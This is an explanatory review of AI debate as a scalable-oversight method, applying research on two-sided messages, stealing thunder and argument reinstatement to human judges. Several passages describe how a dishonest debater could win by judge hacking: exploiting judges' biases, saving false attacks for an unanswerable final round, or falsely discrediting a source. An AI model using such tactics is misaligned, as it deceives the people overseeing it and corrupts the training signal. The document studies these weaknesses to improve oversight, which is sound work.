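# The psychology of refutation and two-sided persuasion, applied to human judges of AI debates

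## AI debate and the person who judges it

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a judge, human or machine, decides between them. Researchers developed it as a form of scalable oversight, a term for methods of supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people overseeing them. The judge only needs to be able to tell which side is right after hearing each attack the other's argument, and does not need to be able to answer the question alone.

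Whether people can do this is partly a question of psychology, and the relevant research is much older than AI debate. Psychologists have studied how listeners respond to messages that mention opposing arguments. Legal researchers have examined how jurors weigh opposing witnesses, and argumentation scholars have examined how a reply affects the claim it attacks. Little of this research was about AI, but the people in these studies had much the same task as a debate judge. They heard a claim and a reply to it, and had to decide what to believe.

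### How a debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the simplest version in five steps:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: each agent maximises its own chance of winning, and one agent's gain is the other's loss.

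The judge works from a plain instruction, for example to choose the agent who said the most useful true thing.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two agents advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge initially favours Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The judge had forgotten about passports and now favours Alice. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. His reply gives no new reason to go to Bali, but it removes the objection, and Bob wins unless Alice can answer him.

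Neither agent mentioned beaches, prices or the time of year. The full case for a destination is a large tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that one path is enough if both agents are strong, since each will have chosen the points most favourable to itself. They compare this with Go, where a novice who cannot evaluate any of the moves can still count the score at the end of a game between two experts. They also give a mathematical version, with a fast algorithm in place of the human judge. If both agents argue optimally, debate can then settle any problem in the complexity class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in many board games, whereas checking one agent's answer without an opponent can settle only problems in the smaller class NP. They present the result as an analogy, since it assumes a judge who applies a fixed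 test without error, which people do not do.

### From verdict to training signal

Developers can also use the judge's verdicts to train AI systems. In the 2018 proposal, an AI system debates a copy of itself, much as game-playing programs learned Go, and the judge's decision supplies the reward. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates.

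In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train a single model to play both sides of a debate, with a weaker AI model as judge. One player solves a mathematics problem and the other criticises the solution. The judge then decides the same exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes go to the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of statement that earned more reward.

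The reward would be calculated the same way with human votes. In either case it depends only on who won, so a debater who wins because the judge misread something gets the same reward as one who wins on a sound point. This makes judge hacking possible, where a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

### The central assumption

Irving and colleagues argue that the usefulness of debate depends on whether debaters find it "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If they do, the researchers hope that training will reach an equilibrium in which both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because an opponent could exploit any lie. They say that whether lying is harder in a particular setting is an empirical question.

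A game they played informally shows the reasoning. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. Each debater may reveal one pixel to the judge and can otherwise only make claims. Suppose Alice says truthfully that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, has to explain the green, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie commits Bob to another, until the dispute comes down to a pixel that the judge can check.

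This works only if the honest debater finds the flaw and the judge then recognizes it as one. The first step depends on the AI's capability and the second on people. In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues are fairly worried about the second. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues also intend a debater to lose over a single exposed flaw, even after making several other points, but they suspect that judges may find this unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak point, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may go on believing the moving one.

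Under the original rules, neither debater has to lie, since both may defend the same answer. In most experiments, researchers instead assign the true answer to one debater and a false answer to the other, to test whether the honest one wins.

### Consultancy and the two speaking formats

To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers need to compare debate with a setup that has no opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual one, called consultancy. A single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge may question the adviser before deciding. In the paper's experiment, judges answered questions about short stories they had not read. The researchers doubled the adviser's length limit so that a consultancy round could contain as much argument as a debate round.

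Consultancy was meant as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training AI systems on people's ratings of their outputs. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, that method teaches a system to sound truthful whether or not it is. In consultancy, the adviser is ordered to mislead in half of the sessions, which makes this danger explicit.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this also makes it a rather easy baseline to beat. They add a harder test, in which the judge answers alone, and a variant called open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) record each judge's opinion before the debate and compare it with the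 verdict afterwards.

Debates also differ in what the speakers can see. In a simultaneous debate, neither side sees the other's speech for the current round before writing its own. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used this format in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where both debaters read the earlier rounds before writing their next arguments. In a sequential debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's contribution before replying. Michael and colleagues combined the two formats, with simultaneous opening statements followed by alternating turns.

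The format determines which claims a debater can answer. In a simultaneous debate, a rebuttal comes one round after the claim it answers, so neither side can answer what the other says in the last round. In a sequential debate, only the second speaker gets a final speech that the opponent can't answer. Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous speeches because their earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), had found that the sequential format favoured the second debater. They also prepared two versions of every debate, with the order of the arguments swapped.

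### Why the judge has to be tested

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that no amount of machine-learning research would show whether people are good enough judges. They pictured debate as an amplifier. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust when someone points out the bias could reach better answers than anyone could give unaided, while a judge who welcomes misleading evidence would reward debaters for supplying more of it. On this view, debate works if the judge's ability is above some threshold and fails otherwise, though they call the threshold only an intuition and add that it may differ from question to question.

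"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed experiments made up entirely of people, with human debaters standing in for AI systems. Each experiment would test whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. The result may depend on how skilled the debaters are at lying. Many people lie badly, from reluctance or lack of practice, so honesty might beat unpractised debaters and still lose to an AI system trained on thousands of verdicts. The task must have a true answer that the experimenters know and the judge doesn't, a plausible false answer, and at least a few facts the judge can check.

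In one of their own informal trials, a debate on theoretical computer science, a layperson who had been present throughout misunderstood the question and so picked the liar. The honest debater did not know about the misunderstanding and never corrected it. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions along the way, and everyone who judged it identified the honest side. Two informal debates prove very little, but the judge's mistake in the first had nothing to do with the strength of the arguments.

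Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also calls for experiments to determine which side of the threshold human judges fall on. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, launched a research fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 and has since announced total support of £27 million and a first 60 grants. The fund's research agenda includes a chapter on psychology, *Cognitive Science*, whose first topic is "systematic human error". The chapter lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and idiosyncratic prior beliefs as sources of error in training signals. One of its open problems, which is close to the debate judge's task, is whether people can tell which of two copies of a strong model is correct when one points out flaws in the other's argument.

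Judges' systematic errors matter more than their random ones because a debater can learn to produce a mistake that most judges make in the same direction, whereas random mistakes tend to cancel over many verdicts. Psychologists have catalogued many systematic errors. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (2026) that researchers have rarely applied this literature to how people evaluate open-ended text.

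### Persuasion and discrimination

Applying persuasion research to AI debate is not straightforward, because most of it measures persuasion, or movement toward whoever speaks or uses a tactic. A debate needs its judge to move toward the true answer, which is discrimination. A typical persuasion study measures whether a message changed people's attitudes to a policy or a product, where there may be no true answer. It can show that a tactic works without showing whether the tactic makes people right more often.

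Debate researchers can separate persuasiveness from correctness because they know the answers. Khan and colleagues measure a debater's persuasiveness by how often it wins when it argues both sides of each question. Separately, they compare its success in defending correct and incorrect answers. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes rating a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. This connects the two measures, because persuasion does no harm in a design where the truth persuades best.

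An example with invented numbers shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose that, without special tactics, the log-odds of a judge choosing the true side are 0.4. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Log-odds of *x* correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), so 0.4 means that about 60% of judges choose correctly. Now suppose that some tactic, perhaps a confident tone, adds 0.5 to the log-odds of whichever side uses it.

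| Who uses the tactic | Log-odds of choosing the true side | Judges who choose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| Only the true side | 0.9 | 71.1% |
| Only the false side | −0.1 | 47.5% |
| Both sides | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| One side, picked at random | 0.9 or −0.1 | 59.3% on average |

In the last row, the tactic is clearly persuasive. Averaged over the two assignments, judges side with the debater who uses it about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if it had no effect, but accuracy falls by less than one point because the tactic helps the true side about as often as it hurts it. The large loss in accuracy comes when only the false side uses the tactic, and judges are then right less than half the time.

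Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this distinction in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They added four kinds of rhetorical tactic to debates about detective stories, sometimes on the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes on the side accusing an innocent suspect. They found a shift of 8.6 percentage points toward the side with the tactic, compared with 11.8 points in the invented example. Neither number measures how much accuracy a debate would lose, because that depends on which side uses the tactic, and two copies of one model with the same training may well use it equally.

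The calculation assumes that the tactic doesn't change the original 0.4, but some tactics might. If both debaters bury the evidence in long speeches and the judge's grasp of it falls from 0.4 to 0.2, accuracy drops to 55%, even though neither side has gained an advantage.

Researchers report effects like these in several units. A correlation (*r*) runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. An *r* of 0.10 between hearing a message and accepting its claim corresponds to roughly 55% acceptance among people who heard the message and 45% among those who didn't. A standardised difference (*d*) is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When the groups are of equal size, a small *d* is about twice the matching *r*. Some results are given in percentage points, where a rise in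 accuracy from 50% to 60% is ten points.

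## Messages that raise and answer the other side's arguments

A debater who knows of a weakness in its own case can mention it, or leave it out and hope that nobody else raises it. Psychologists began studying this choice in the 1940s, mostly with speakers who faced no opponent. They compared one-sided messages, which omit the arguments against the speaker's position, with two-sided messages, which mention them. A two-sided message is refutational if it answers those arguments and non-refutational if it only mentions them.

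### The wartime experiments

Early in 1945 the US Army worried that soldiers were too optimistic about how soon the war would end. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, psychologists working for the Army, used this topic to test one-sided and two-sided messages. They published the results in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949), and their account also appears in Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960).

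The Army's radio service recorded two versions of a talk about the war in the Pacific. In both, a commentator argued that defeating Japan would take at least two years after victory in Europe. The one-sided version lasted fifteen minutes and covered the long distances, Japan's stockpiles, the large part of its army that American troops had not yet fought, and the determination of its people. The two-sided version added four minutes on American advantages, such as naval superiority and Japan's shipping losses. The commentator did not dispute these advantages but argued that the war would be long despite them.

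In the first week of April, soldiers in eight training companies filled in an anonymous survey that included a question about how long the war would last. The following week, one platoon from each company heard the one-sided talk, another heard the two-sided talk and a third heard neither. All the men then answered the question again, on a form presented as a survey of their opinions of the meeting. Hovland and colleagues took the percentage of men whose estimates had risen by at least half a year, subtracted the percentage whose estimates had fallen, and corrected for changes among the men who heard no talk. They could match both answers for 214 men in each talk group and 197 in the control group.

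Across all the men, the two talks had almost exactly the same effect. The researchers found differences when they divided the men by their first estimate and their schooling.

| Group | Net change to a longer estimate, one-sided talk | Net change to a longer estimate, two-sided talk |
|---|---|---|
| All who first expected a short war | 36% | 48% |
| All who first expected a long war | 52% | 23% |
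| Not high-school graduates, expected a short war | 44% | 51% |
| Not high-school graduates, expected a long war | 64% | −3% |
| High-school graduates, expected a short war | 30% | 44% |
| High-school graduates, expected a long war | 39% | 54% |

Hovland and colleagues concluded that two-sided messages work better on people who disagree with the speaker and on educated people, while one-sided messages work better on people who already agree and on the less educated. Cohen (1964), in *The Communication*, therefore advised speakers to find out what their audience believes and how educated it is before choosing which kind of message to use.

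The last four rows give weaker support for this advice than the first two. The two-sided talk did better in three of the four groups, including the graduates who already agreed with it. The one-sided talk did better only among men who already agreed and had not finished high school, probably about thirty men per talk. Hovland and colleagues calculated that a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, but warned that results for such small groups were unstable.

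Neither talk mentioned that the Soviet Union might join the fight against Japan, an important argument for a short war. Less than a week before the soldiers heard the talks, the Soviet government had announced that it would not renew its non-aggression pact with Japan. When the researchers asked what was missing, 23% of the men who heard the two-sided talk mentioned Soviet help, compared with 13% of those who heard the one-sided talk. Among men who had expected a short war and a great deal of Soviet help, 37% thought the two-sided talk did a good job of giving the facts, compared with 53% for the one-sided talk. The two-sided talk still changed more of these men's estimates, but by seven percentage points, compared with sixteen among the other men who had expected a short war.

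Hovland and colleagues concluded that a speaker who appears to cover both sides must include every important opposing argument the audience knows. A debater who answers the easy objections but skips the hard one may therefore do worse than one who answers none, especially since the opponent can point out the omission.

In an experiment by Lumsdaine and Janis (1953), as Cohen describes it, people first heard a one-sided or a two-sided talk arguing that the Soviet Union would be unable to produce atomic bombs for many years. A week later, half of each group heard a reply that developed the opposing arguments from the two-sided talk and added some new ones. Among people who heard no reply, the two talks were equally persuasive. Among people who heard the reply, those who had heard the two-sided talk resisted it better.

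Of the early experiments, this one most resembles a debate, though its participants had a week between the claim and the reply. Cohen mentions a suggestion by the psychologist Leon Festinger that the two-sided talk, by presenting the subject as controversial, may have prompted more discussion during that week, and that people may have held on to opinions their friends shared. A judge who reads a whole debate in one sitting has no time to discuss the claim with friends before reading the reply.

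### Averages across many studies

Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found that the effect of raising opposing arguments depends on whether the speaker answers them. Allen (1991) found that refutational messages persuaded people best, followed by one-sided messages and then non-refutational ones. O'Keefe (1999) found the same ranking across 107 studies.

In *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), O'Keefe reports that refutational messages were on average more persuasive than one-sided ones across 42 studies (*r* = 0.08, which corresponds to about 54% of people accepting the claim instead of 46%). Across 65 studies, non-refutational messages were on average less persuasive than one-sided ones (*r* = −0.05, or about 47.5% acceptance instead of 52.5%). In *Testing a model of message sidedness* (1990), Allen, Hale and colleagues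 compared all three types directly, using 17 different messages, and found the same ranking.

O'Keefe also found that the audience's initial position and education made little difference. This contradicts the advice from the wartime experiment. That advice rested heavily on one small group of soldiers, so O'Keefe's result is the safer guide.

Advertising is an exception to the ranking. O'Keefe found that non-refutational advertisements were about as persuasive as one-sided ones, and Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of advertising studies found that two-sided advertisements produced more favourable attitudes to the brand and stronger intentions to buy. Shoppers expect advertisers to hide faults, so admitting one may increase their trust overall. Some faults also make a product's virtues easier to believe. *Counterfinality*, a psychology paper that reviews this research, gives the example of ice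 cream, which may seem tastier if the advertiser admits that it is high in calories. Debaters have less to gain from such admissions, because an advertiser can choose a minor or flattering fault, while an opponent in a debate will look for the most damaging one.

Small averages like these are normal in persuasion research. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed 30 meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. Each meta-analysis examined a different choice a speaker can make, such as whether to use humour or tell a story. The median of the 30 average effects was about *r* = 0.10, and O'Keefe and Hoeken warn that even this may be too high if researchers tended not to report weak results.

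These numbers measure the difference between two messages' effects, which can be small even when both messages are persuasive. In the wartime experiment, the two talks had nearly identical effects, but each moved a net of about 40% of the men toward a longer estimate.

O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated a prediction interval for each choice, the range that should contain the effect in 95% of similar future studies. For 28 of the 30 choices, the range included both positive and negative values. The option that works better on average may therefore be the worse one for a particular message. For two-sided versus one-sided messages, the average effect was −0.002, and the range ran from −0.277 to 0.273.

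The average is near zero because it combines refutational and non-refutational messages. If 42 studies average 0.08 and 65 average −0.05, all 107 together average about 0.001. By a rough calculation from the same numbers, this distinction accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in effects. The rest comes from other differences between messages, audiences and studies. O'Keefe and Hoeken tried to narrow the range by examining 28 combinations of two conditions for one-sided and two-sided messages, but the range still included zero in at least 25 of them.

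Allen and colleagues, by contrast, found consistent effects across their 17 messages. But one team using one procedure will usually get more uniform results than dozens of teams with different topics and audiences, so the wide range across teams is probably more relevant to a new setting such as AI debate. That range also means a trained debater could find the versions that work unusually well, a problem discussed in a later section.

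Adding more evidence had a larger and more reliable effect than mentioning the other side, with an average of 0.225 and a range from 0.040 to 0.395. The Army's two-sided talk was four minutes longer than the one-sided talk, so the commentator did not have to drop any evidence to make room for the American advantages. But debaters usually have a length limit, so one that spends a fifth of its speech on objections has to drop some evidence, and may lose more from that than it gains from the answers.

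Small effects are also hard to detect. O'Keefe and Hoeken note that a study needs 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10, while the median study in their review had 161. An experiment on the same tactic in AI debates would need similarly many human judges, or many verdicts from each.

### Why answering objections might help

One explanation is that a speaker who raises objections may seem fairer and better informed, and therefore more credible. This fits the results in advertising, but it cannot explain the ranking elsewhere. A speaker there who raises an objection without answering it is at least as candid as one who answers it, but persuades fewer people than a speaker who raises no objections.

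The wartime experiment also gives little support to the credibility explanation. The men rated the two-sided talk slightly lower than the one-sided talk for giving the facts (54% against 61%), so its success with men who expected a short war probably did not come from seeming more complete. The missing argument about Soviet help may have lowered the rating. In an earlier trial of the recordings with 347 men, when Soviet help was less prominent in the news, the two-sided talk seemed more complete than the one-sided talk.

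Hovland and colleagues had expected a one-sided talk to make sceptical listeners distrust the speaker and rehearse their own arguments. If so, answering those arguments should leave listeners with fewer counterarguments and less reason to discount the message, and the effect should depend on what they already know. Cohen reports later experiments in which a message was less persuasive when it included opposing facts that were new to the audience or left out ones that were well known. The soldiers' response to the missing Soviet argument fits this pattern. O'Keefe's finding about initial position fits it less well, since people who disagree with a speaker should have more counterarguments to rehearse. Judges in AI debates often have very few counterarguments of their own. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, for example, the judges had not read the stories, so most of the objections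 they considered had to come from the debaters.

Xu and Petty propose a more personal reason, that people appreciate a speaker who acknowledges their view. In their *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for Morally Based Attitudes* (2021), people read a message that opposed their position and then rated how open they were to reconsidering it. After a one-sided message, people whose attitudes had a stronger moral basis were less open than others, but this difference disappeared after a two-sided message. The acknowledgement had to be respectful. According to the British Psychological Society's *People on opposite sides*, two-sided messages that acknowledged only feeble arguments, such as that guns make upsetting loud noises, did no better than one-sided ones in a follow-up experiment.

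*Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes* (Xu and Petty, 2022) extended the finding to other strong attitudes, including those based on political identity, in three studies with 963 participants. The stronger the attitude, the greater the benefit of a two-sided message over a one-sided one. The measurements suggest that this happened because participants appreciated having their side acknowledged, not because they thought better of the speaker, which is further evidence against credibility as a general explanation.

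Xu and Petty found this effect on people's openness, but not on their attitudes. A debate judge has to give a verdict, so a change in openness is of limited use. Beliefs may be harder to change than openness. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) reports three experiments with 1,124 supporters of homeopathy. The two-sided messages mentioned individual studies in favour of homeopathy as well as the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo. They did not change reported beliefs more than a message that gave only the consensus.

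Another explanation is that hearing a weak attack on a belief refuted prepares listeners to resist later attacks. William McGuire compared this to vaccination, which prepares the body with a weakened virus. McGuire (1961) tested this inoculation theory on health beliefs that students accepted as truisms, such as that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to detect tuberculosis. The experiment compared a refutational defence, which answers attacks on the belief, with a supportive defence, which only gives reasons for holding it. Earlier experiments had shown that a refutational defence gave some protection against new arguments, but less than against the arguments it had answered. A 2010 meta-analysis of 54 cases by Banas and Rains found that inoculation gave more resistance than supportive messages did, and that it worked about equally well against new and familiar arguments.

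Inoculation would explain why the two talks in Lumsdaine and Janis's experiment differed in effect only once people had heard a reply. It does not explain why refutational messages also persuade more people when no attack follows. McGuire's students had probably never heard anyone question their beliefs. Debate judges expect to hear both sides and may have no belief to protect, so inoculation may work differently on them.

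A simpler explanation for the ranking is that an unanswered objection gives the audience a reason to doubt the claim, and a good answer removes that reason. Credibility, appreciation and inoculation may add to this effect in particular settings, but none predicts the ranking as directly.

### When the opponent will raise the objection anyway

In most of these experiments, a speaker who left out an objection could hope that the audience would never think of it. A debater facing a capable opponent has much less reason to hope so, because the judge will probably hear the objection anyway. The debater mainly decides who raises it first, so mentioning it without a good answer does less harm than it would in an ordinary persuasive message.

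Trial lawyers who know something damaging about their own client or witness can disclose it before the other side does, a tactic known as stealing thunder. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, tested it on mock jurors, research participants who give a verdict on a staged trial. Some jurors heard no damaging information, some heard it only from the opposing lawyer, and others heard it first from the lawyer whose case it hurt. In both a criminal and a civil case, the information did less harm when that lawyer disclosed it first. From a statistical analysis of the jurors' ratings, the researchers concluded that disclosure worked by increasing credibility. That explanation is weak for ordinary messages but may be stronger when the audience can see that the speaker had something to hide.

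In *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited*, Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) found that a lawyer who volunteers damaging information does not also have to play it down. They also found evidence that jurors interpreted the information as less damaging when the lawyer had volunteered it. The tactic stopped working when the opposing lawyer pointed it out to the jurors. An AI debater could likewise tell the judge that its opponent had admitted a weakness only to make it seem minor. If trained debaters learn this response, stealing thunder may help them less than it helped the lawyers.

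The debate format also affects whether a debater can disclose a weakness before the opponent attacks it. In a sequential debate, the first speaker can do so before the opponent speaks. In a simultaneous debate, the judge receives both opening speeches in the same round, so a debater can disclose a weakness first only if the opponent saves that attack for later. Two copies of the same model may be good at predicting each other's objections, which would help a debater choose which weaknesses to disclose early but would also help the opponent prepare for the disclosure.

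Together, these studies predict that a debater will win more often if it raises and answers the strongest objection to its case before the opponent does. If it has no good answer, it should do better by admitting the weakness than by waiting for the attack. The benefit should be small on average, and raising the problem first will sometimes hurt the debater.

Suppose the benefit equals O'Keefe's average for refutational messages, an *r* of 0.08, which adds about 0.3 to a debater's log-odds of winning. In the earlier example, about 60% of judges chose correctly when neither side used any special tactics. That share would rise to about 67% if only the true side answered objections in advance, fall to about 52% if only the false side did, and stay at 60% if both did.

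The prediction is the same for a debater defending a false answer. The researchers varied how a speaker handled objections but kept the conclusion fixed, so they could not tell whether true conclusions benefit more. An honest debater may have better answers, and O'Keefe notes that people who examine a message closely are more sensitive to the quality of its arguments. But both early experiments used two-sided talks to argue for conclusions that proved false. Japan surrendered about three months after victory in Europe, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

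## How people weigh an argument, a rebuttal and a reply to it

A debater that has not dealt with an objection in advance has to answer it after the opponent raises it. The judge then has to weigh the original argument, the objection and the reply. Logicians have a simple standard for doing this, and several groups of researchers have compared it with what people do.

### The logical standard

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed abstract argumentation, a theory that ignores the content of arguments and considers only which ones attack which. A common way of applying it is to label arguments "in" (acceptable) or "out" (defeated) by two rules:

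- An argument is in if every argument that attacks it is out. An argument that nothing attacks is therefore in.
- An argument is out if at least one argument that attacks it is in.

The example below is adapted from one that Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) gave to members of the public in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*.

| Step | New argument | Labels after this step |
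|---|---|---|
| A | The battery in Alex's car does not work, so the car will halt. | A in |
| B | Alex got a new battery today, so the battery works. | A out, B in |
| C | The garage did not open today, so Alex did not get a new battery. | A in, B out, C in |

At the third step, argument A regains the status it had at the first. Logicians call this reinstatement. In the holiday example from the original debate proposal, the expedited passport service reinstated the case for Bali. The labels have no degrees, so a reinstated argument is exactly as acceptable as one that nobody has attacked.

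The rules give a less definite result when two arguments attack each other. A reader can then accept either one and reject the other, or, more cautiously, accept neither.

### How far confidence recovers

Rahwan and colleagues approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and other public places in Dubai. Each person read six sets of arguments like the one about Alex's car. They rated the conclusion of A from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true), first with A alone, then with A and B, and then with all three arguments. The average ratings were 5.9, 4.0 and 5.2. The attack lowered the average by 1.9 points, and the reply restored 1.2 of them, or about 63%.

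Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, repeated the experiment with 103 people and also found a partial recovery. Participants gave A an average rating of 5.61 when they saw it alone and 5.21 after they saw the reply.

Rahwan and colleagues suggested that hearing one objection may lead people to consider others that the reply does not answer. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues tested versions of this idea in two experiments. In one, people saw all three arguments at once, so no objection came as a surprise. Their average rating was 5.12, about the same as when the arguments came one at a time. In the other, people first read the general rules behind the arguments, for example that a battery works if someone changed it the same day. Reading the rules should have alerted them to possible objections and lowered their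 first rating, but it raised their ratings both before the attack and after the reply. The reply still did not fully restore the first rating.

A simpler explanation is that the replies were only partly convincing. Rahwan and colleagues asked a separate group of 18 people to rate the conclusion of B. The average rating was 5.1 when B appeared alone and 4.1 when C appeared with it, close to the scale's midpoint of 4, which means "as false as true". People who still half believe that Alex has a new battery have a good reason not to return to full confidence that the car will halt.

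Because recovery is only partial, a false attack can harm an honest debater even after a good answer. Leaving the attack unanswered is much worse. In the Dubai experiment, an unanswered attack led to a loss of 1.9 points, compared with 0.7 for an answered one. A debater in a simultaneous debate may therefore gain by saving a false attack for the last round, when the opponent can no longer reply.

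The honest debater can also attack, and if judges lose equal confidence in both sides, neither gains an advantage. But when a reply restores only part of the confidence lost to an attack, the dishonest debater benefits if false attacks are easier to make than to answer, or if answering them takes up space the honest debater needs for its own case.

Rahwan and colleagues advise artificial agents to avoid discussions that might reveal an objection, even one they can answer. This seems to conflict with O'Keefe's finding in favour of refutational messages. But people in the Dubai experiment began with high confidence in argument A and had little reason to think of the objection themselves. Someone who already has doubts may gain more from hearing them answered. The advice is also of little use against a capable opponent, who is likely to raise the objection.

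### From ratings to verdicts

A judge who loses some confidence in an argument may still accept it. In *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2018), students marked each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, first alone and then again after discussing the arguments in small groups. Among the 45 students who saw three-step sets, a large majority accepted the argument (A) and the reply (C) and rejected the rebuttal (B) in their final answers, as Dung's rules require. This is compatible with partial recovery, since an average rating of 5.2 is still on the "true" side of the scale.

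The exception was a set of news reports in which A was the claim that Donald Trump had shot a lion. After the reply, only 40% of the students accepted A, and another 40% rejected it. Cramer and Guillaume suggest that the students found the claim implausible or trusted news reports less than scientific publications.

To reduce the influence of outside knowledge, the same researchers set their next experiment on an imaginary island with buried treasure. In *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019), 61 students read sets of up to eight arguments by islanders, some of whom called others untrustworthy. The two most successful formal theories each predicted about 75% of the students' final answers, compared with 33% for guessing. Unlike the usual debate judge, the students had a diagram showing which arguments attacked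 which, and a group discussion to help them.

People are less likely to return to the first claim when the reply only casts doubt on the rebuttal. For *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans* (2014), Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren gave each of 161 people one of eight short texts. In one text, a politician argued that a region's citizens would be poorer if it became independent, and an economist presented a document showing that they would not. Of its readers, 63% sided with the economist. Another version added that newer research disputed the document. Of the people who read that version, 68% said they could not tell who was right, and only 21% sided with the politician.

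The formal theory used by Cerutti and colleagues also predicts indecision here, because the document and the newer research contradict each other. It predicts indecision again for a text about a romantic relationship, but 48% of readers sided with the first speaker and only 16% were undecided. Each text had only about 20 readers, so these percentages are rough. In most AI debates the judge has to choose a side, so an undecided judge may choose on some other basis, such as style.

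People can also misunderstand what a reply is meant to show. In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, Polberg and Hunter (2017) collected 40 responses to each of two dialogues about flu vaccines. Few people changed sides. In the first dialogue, 75% disagreed at every step with the claim that hospital staff do not need flu shots, and 17.5% agreed with it at every step.

In the second dialogue, one speaker falsely claimed that the children's vaccine contained mercury. The other replied that manufacturers had removed the mercury-based preservative more than 15 years earlier. A few participants believed the false claim, and the reply did not change their minds. Some of them took the reply as an admission that the preservative had been dangerous. These participants were too few to show how common the problem is. An honest debater could still reduce the risk by explaining what its reply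 does and does not imply.

### Rebutting and undercutting

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways of defeating an argument. A rebutting reply supports the opposite conclusion, while an undercutting reply breaks the link between the reason and the conclusion. Suppose someone argues that an object is red because it looks red. A witness who says it is blue rebuts the argument. Someone who points out that a red lamp is shining on the object undercuts the argument without giving any reason to think the object is another colour. The object would look red under the lamp whether or not it was red.

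People treat a reply that contradicts an argument's conclusion differently from one that questions its source. In Cramer and Guillaume's *Directionality of Attacks in Natural Language Argumentation*, 27 students read pairs of arguments and decided which to accept. When the two arguments had opposite conclusions and neither had better support, the students left both undecided in 65% of cases. When one argument questioned the trustworthiness of the other's source, they accepted the attacking argument and rejected the other in 77% of cases.

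This suggests that an honest debater should show why the opponent's evidence does not support the opponent's answer, since a contrary claim alone may leave the judge undecided. But undercutting removes only one argument, so the debater still needs positive support for its own answer. A dishonest debater can undercut a sound argument by falsely discrediting its source. Debate judges may distinguish the patterns less clearly than the students did, because the students had instructions and examples showing how to respond to each one.

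An argument can also deny a premise, as B does when it denies that Alex's battery is broken. The students in the same experiment treated such attacks as mutual in 69% of cases. All the intended one-way attacks in the Dubai experiment were of this kind. A reader could reasonably think that the closed garage and the new battery each cast doubt on the other. Dung's rules do not require full recovery if B and C attack each other, so some of the apparent departures from the standard may have come from people reading the attacks as mutual.

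### Degrees of argument strength

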